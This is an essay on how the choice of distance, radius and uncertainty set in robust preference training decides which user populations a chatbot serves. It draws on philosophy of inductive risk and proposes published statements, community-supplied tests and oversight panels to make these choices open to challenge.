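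The expected drawback is clearer in the paper's robust reward models. On RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models, the average score rose from 72.3 to 72.9 at a radius of 0.2. The reasoning score rose from 66.8 to 71.4, but the difficult chat score fell from 45.0 to 42.5. At a radius of 0.4, the average fell to 61.0. Someone who mainly uses a chatbot for difficult conversations might reasonably object to choosing the radius with the best average.

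Philosophers of science have discussed this kind of decision for decades under the name "inductive risk". Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we should demand much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

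Leaving a population out of the set is much like accepting the hypothesis that its members will not be among the users. If the developer is wrong, those people get poor advice, while including a population that never turns up makes the advice slightly worse for everybody else with no benefit. Better forecasts would help the developer estimate how likely each mistake is, but not how bad it is for someone with ageing parents to get advice that ignores their sense of duty.

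Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), extended Rudner's argument to earlier stages of research, including the choice of method and the classification of evidence. In one of Douglas's cases, pathologists studying whether dioxins cause cancer in rats disagreed about which liver slides showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as tumours makes unnecessary regulation more likely, and leaving them out makes harm to the public more likely. The ground cost is also an early choice of this kind, because it determines which populations engineers include when they later compare worst-case losses.

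According to *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010), every set of distributions in robust optimisation corresponds exactly to a measure of risk, and researchers have also derived sets from stated attitudes to risk. For example, a developer might care about the average loss among the worst-served 10% of people. The matching set contains every distribution in which no record's share grows more than tenfold. With the ordinary model, the worst-served 10% are the ten people who want C and 90 of the people who want B, and their average loss is 1.2. Most people could discuss whether 10% is the right share to worry about, though they would struggle to discuss a set of distributions.

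### Objections from the mathematics

The ground cost still matters when a developer can raise the radius. No radius admits a change with an infinite cost, and a radius large enough to admit a change with a finite cost also admits every nearer change. If B is near, the developer in the last example would have to raise the radius from 0.1 to about 0.58 before robust training selected the model that is better for C. By 0.445, the set already includes a population in which nobody wants A any more. Large sets can also make a model much worse. At a radius of 1, which under total variation allows every possible reweighting, the average RewardBench score fell to 46.4.

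The experiments are a better reason for doubt, since much of the benefit of current methods may come from regularisation and little from the distance. In theory, though, the distance determines the regularisation. Lim (2025), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, shows that robust optimisation adds a penalty for how sensitive the average loss is to small departures from the data, and that the uncertainty set determines how this penalty measures sensitivity.

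For a small KL set, the measure of robustness is the standard deviation of the losses. The two alternatives in the table are almost equally robust, at 0.27 for the model that is better for C and 0.28 for the one that is better for B. For total variation, the measure is the gap between the highest and lowest loss, which is 1.3 for the first model and 2.8 for the second. For a Wasserstein set of order 1, it is the steepest rise in loss per unit of ground cost. If B is near, this is 1.6 for the first model and 1.4 for the second, so the second model is more robust.

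These differences may disappear in practice because the algorithms only approximate the exact problem. If so, arguing about the ground cost would be a waste of time, and people would do better to ask how the finished model treats them. But the developer would also have to stop claiming protection against any particular shift.

### Objections about who should decide

Many people would leave the choice of a radius or a divergence to experts, as they leave the strength of a bridge to engineers. Engineers calculate what a bridge can carry, but public authorities set the safety margin through the building codes they adopt. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey suggested a similar division in his 1956 reply to Rudner, arguing that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses because they can report probabilities and let others act on them.

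In robust training, this would mean that experts work out which populations each set contains and what must be given up to protect them, and somebody else chooses between the sets. This division of labour is sensible, but it requires the experts to publish those consequences. The papers in the table of reasons don't list them in terms a user would recognise.

Developers have good grounds for excluding some populations. Suppose many users started to want help defrauding their elderly relatives. Including this population in the set would train the model to be more willing to help with the fraud. A developer should leave it out, however likely such a change in users is. But this is an ethical reason, and expertise in optimisation doesn't make anyone better at deciding which preferences deserve to count.

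A more practical objection is that broader data would remove the need for robustness. Recruiting a hundred religious annotators, and including candidate answers they might want, would probably help the people who want D more than any adjustment to a ground cost. Robustness would still be needed, because preferences stay uncertain even with more data, as *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* argues. A developer also can't recruit next year's users, and still has to decide which kinds of people to recruit.

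Personalisation goes further, because a chatbot that knows a user puts duty to parents first can give that user C without changing anyone else's answers. The share of such people in the population then matters much less. Where people are willing to state their values, this seems better than preparing one model for everybody. But a new user who asks a short question still gets the default answer. Some people have good reasons not to tell a company about their religion, and they would depend on that default the most.

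The worst-case rule may matter more than the distance, and the evidence so far supports this. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, changing the criterion from worst-case score to worst-case regret made a large difference, and no experiment on preference training has shown an effect of that size from the distance alone. But any worst-case rule needs a set of populations to apply to, and the distance determines that set. In the three-model example, a developer who minimised the worst regret, comparing each model with the best of the three for the same population, would make the same choices as before. The model with the lowest worst-case regret is the one that is better for C if C is near (0.09) and the one that is better for B if B is near (0.02). A critic can therefore dispute the choice of distance as well as the worst-case rule.

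### A statement that people could check

To dispute a choice, people first have to know what it is. A radius of 0.1 means nothing to the charity that complained about the chatbot. If the developer in the example treats B as near and assigns an infinite cost to any change to D, it could publish this instead:

- Training prepares for a population in which up to 30% want a neutral survey, or one in which up to 6% put duty to parents first.
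- It does not prepare for a population in which 11% put duty to parents first, or for any in which people want a religious adviser.
- In exchange, the model's confidence in the choice of people who want the answer about their own wishes falls from 90% to 82%.

The statement would have to describe the algorithm that actually ran. WDPO's working version cannot reverse a label, so a statement based on the theory would describe protection that people don't get. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* also warns that robustness to the shifts a set represents "is not universal alignment".

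No list can cover every population, so people should also be able to ask about their own. If the possible answers are few and fixed, a developer can calculate a population's distance from the data and report whether the population is inside the radius. Free text is harder because the developer would need a sample of records from that population.

### Tests from the people affected

Such a sample could also serve as a test. A religious organisation might supply 200 questions that its members ask about their families, together with pairs of answers and the members' choices. The developer would report how often the model agrees with those choices. With 200 independent choices, the margin of error is at most about seven percentage points, which is small enough to spot a model that usually disagrees with the members. Nobody has to agree on a distance first, and the test works even for people who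 were missing from the training data.

In *Contestable AI by Design* (2022), Kars Alfrink and colleagues collected proposals for making AI systems open to challenge. They list five features of systems and six practices for developers, including explanations, requests for human review, tools for outsiders to scrutinise a system, and third-party oversight.

Of these, tools for outside scrutiny and tests by groups seem more useful for robust training than individual appeals. Human review suits a decision about one person, such as a refused benefit, because that person knows about the refusal and can appeal. Someone outside a robustness set isn't told, and sees only advice that doesn't suit them, which could have many causes. The pattern becomes visible only when many people's experiences are compared.

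A group might choose unusual questions to make its case look stronger. The developer could check for this by putting a random selection of the questions to other users who share the group's views.

### What public input has changed so far

AI companies have already asked the public how their models should behave. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues describe how about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot. The researchers turned the results into a list of principles and trained a research model on it. The participants influenced what the model learned, though the researchers decided how to merge and word their proposals.

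In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world for *Collective Alignment*. Participants ranked answers to sensitive questions, and OpenAI compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It found broad agreement and revised the document in some places where participants disagreed with it, choosing the revisions itself.

Both exercises concerned how a model should behave for its current users. Choosing a robustness set is a different decision, about which other populations the model should be ready for. Participants could have made that decision too, if someone had asked them about it in terms of shares of people and kinds of answer.

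Vincent Conitzer, Rachel Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should draw on voting theory when deciding whose feedback to collect and how to combine it. Strategic voting, a standard concern in that theory, applies directly to ground costs. Suppose ten people each propose a cost for changing A into C, and the developer takes the average. If nine propose 0.5 and the tenth proposes 100, the average is 10.45. With a radius of 0.1, the share of people who can change from A to C drops from 20% to about 1%, so one person has nearly ruled the change out. Using the median would prevent this, but it would also ignore a sincere minority.

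### A body that can change the set

Consultation leaves the final decision with the developer. The choice is contestable only if another body can overrule the developer on which preference changes count as small, such as a regulator or a panel with a contractual right to do so. People could still question how its members were chosen, but the members would at least have to give reasons in public, whereas a default setting in a code library can be used without any public justification.

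Robust optimisation usually assumes that somebody has fixed the set before the calculation starts. *A Utility Theory Based Interactive Approach to Robustness in Linear Optimization* (2013) criticises this assumption and proposes a procedure in which the decision maker keeps adjusting the balance between robustness and performance while the problem is being solved. Training a language model takes far longer than solving a linear programme, so a panel could not adjust the balance in the same way. But the developer could train a few small models with different sets and show the panel how each one treats different groups. Lim proposes varying the size of the set to trace the trade-off between performance and robustness, and a panel could use the results to see where extra protection starts to reduce performance a lot.

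The panel would then face a choice like the one in the three-model table. It might decide that raising the probability for C from 5% to 22% justifies a small loss for everyone who wants A, or that helping the larger group who want B comes first. Either decision could be wrong, so the panel would need to revisit it when new test results come in. Developers regularly replace their models, so a revised set could take effect with the next model.

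Small groups would still find it hard to take part. The people who want C make up 1% of the population in the example, and they may have no organisation to write tests for them and may not even know that others share their view. In a service with a million users, however, 1% is 10,000 people, so the developer could find some of them and pay them to help.
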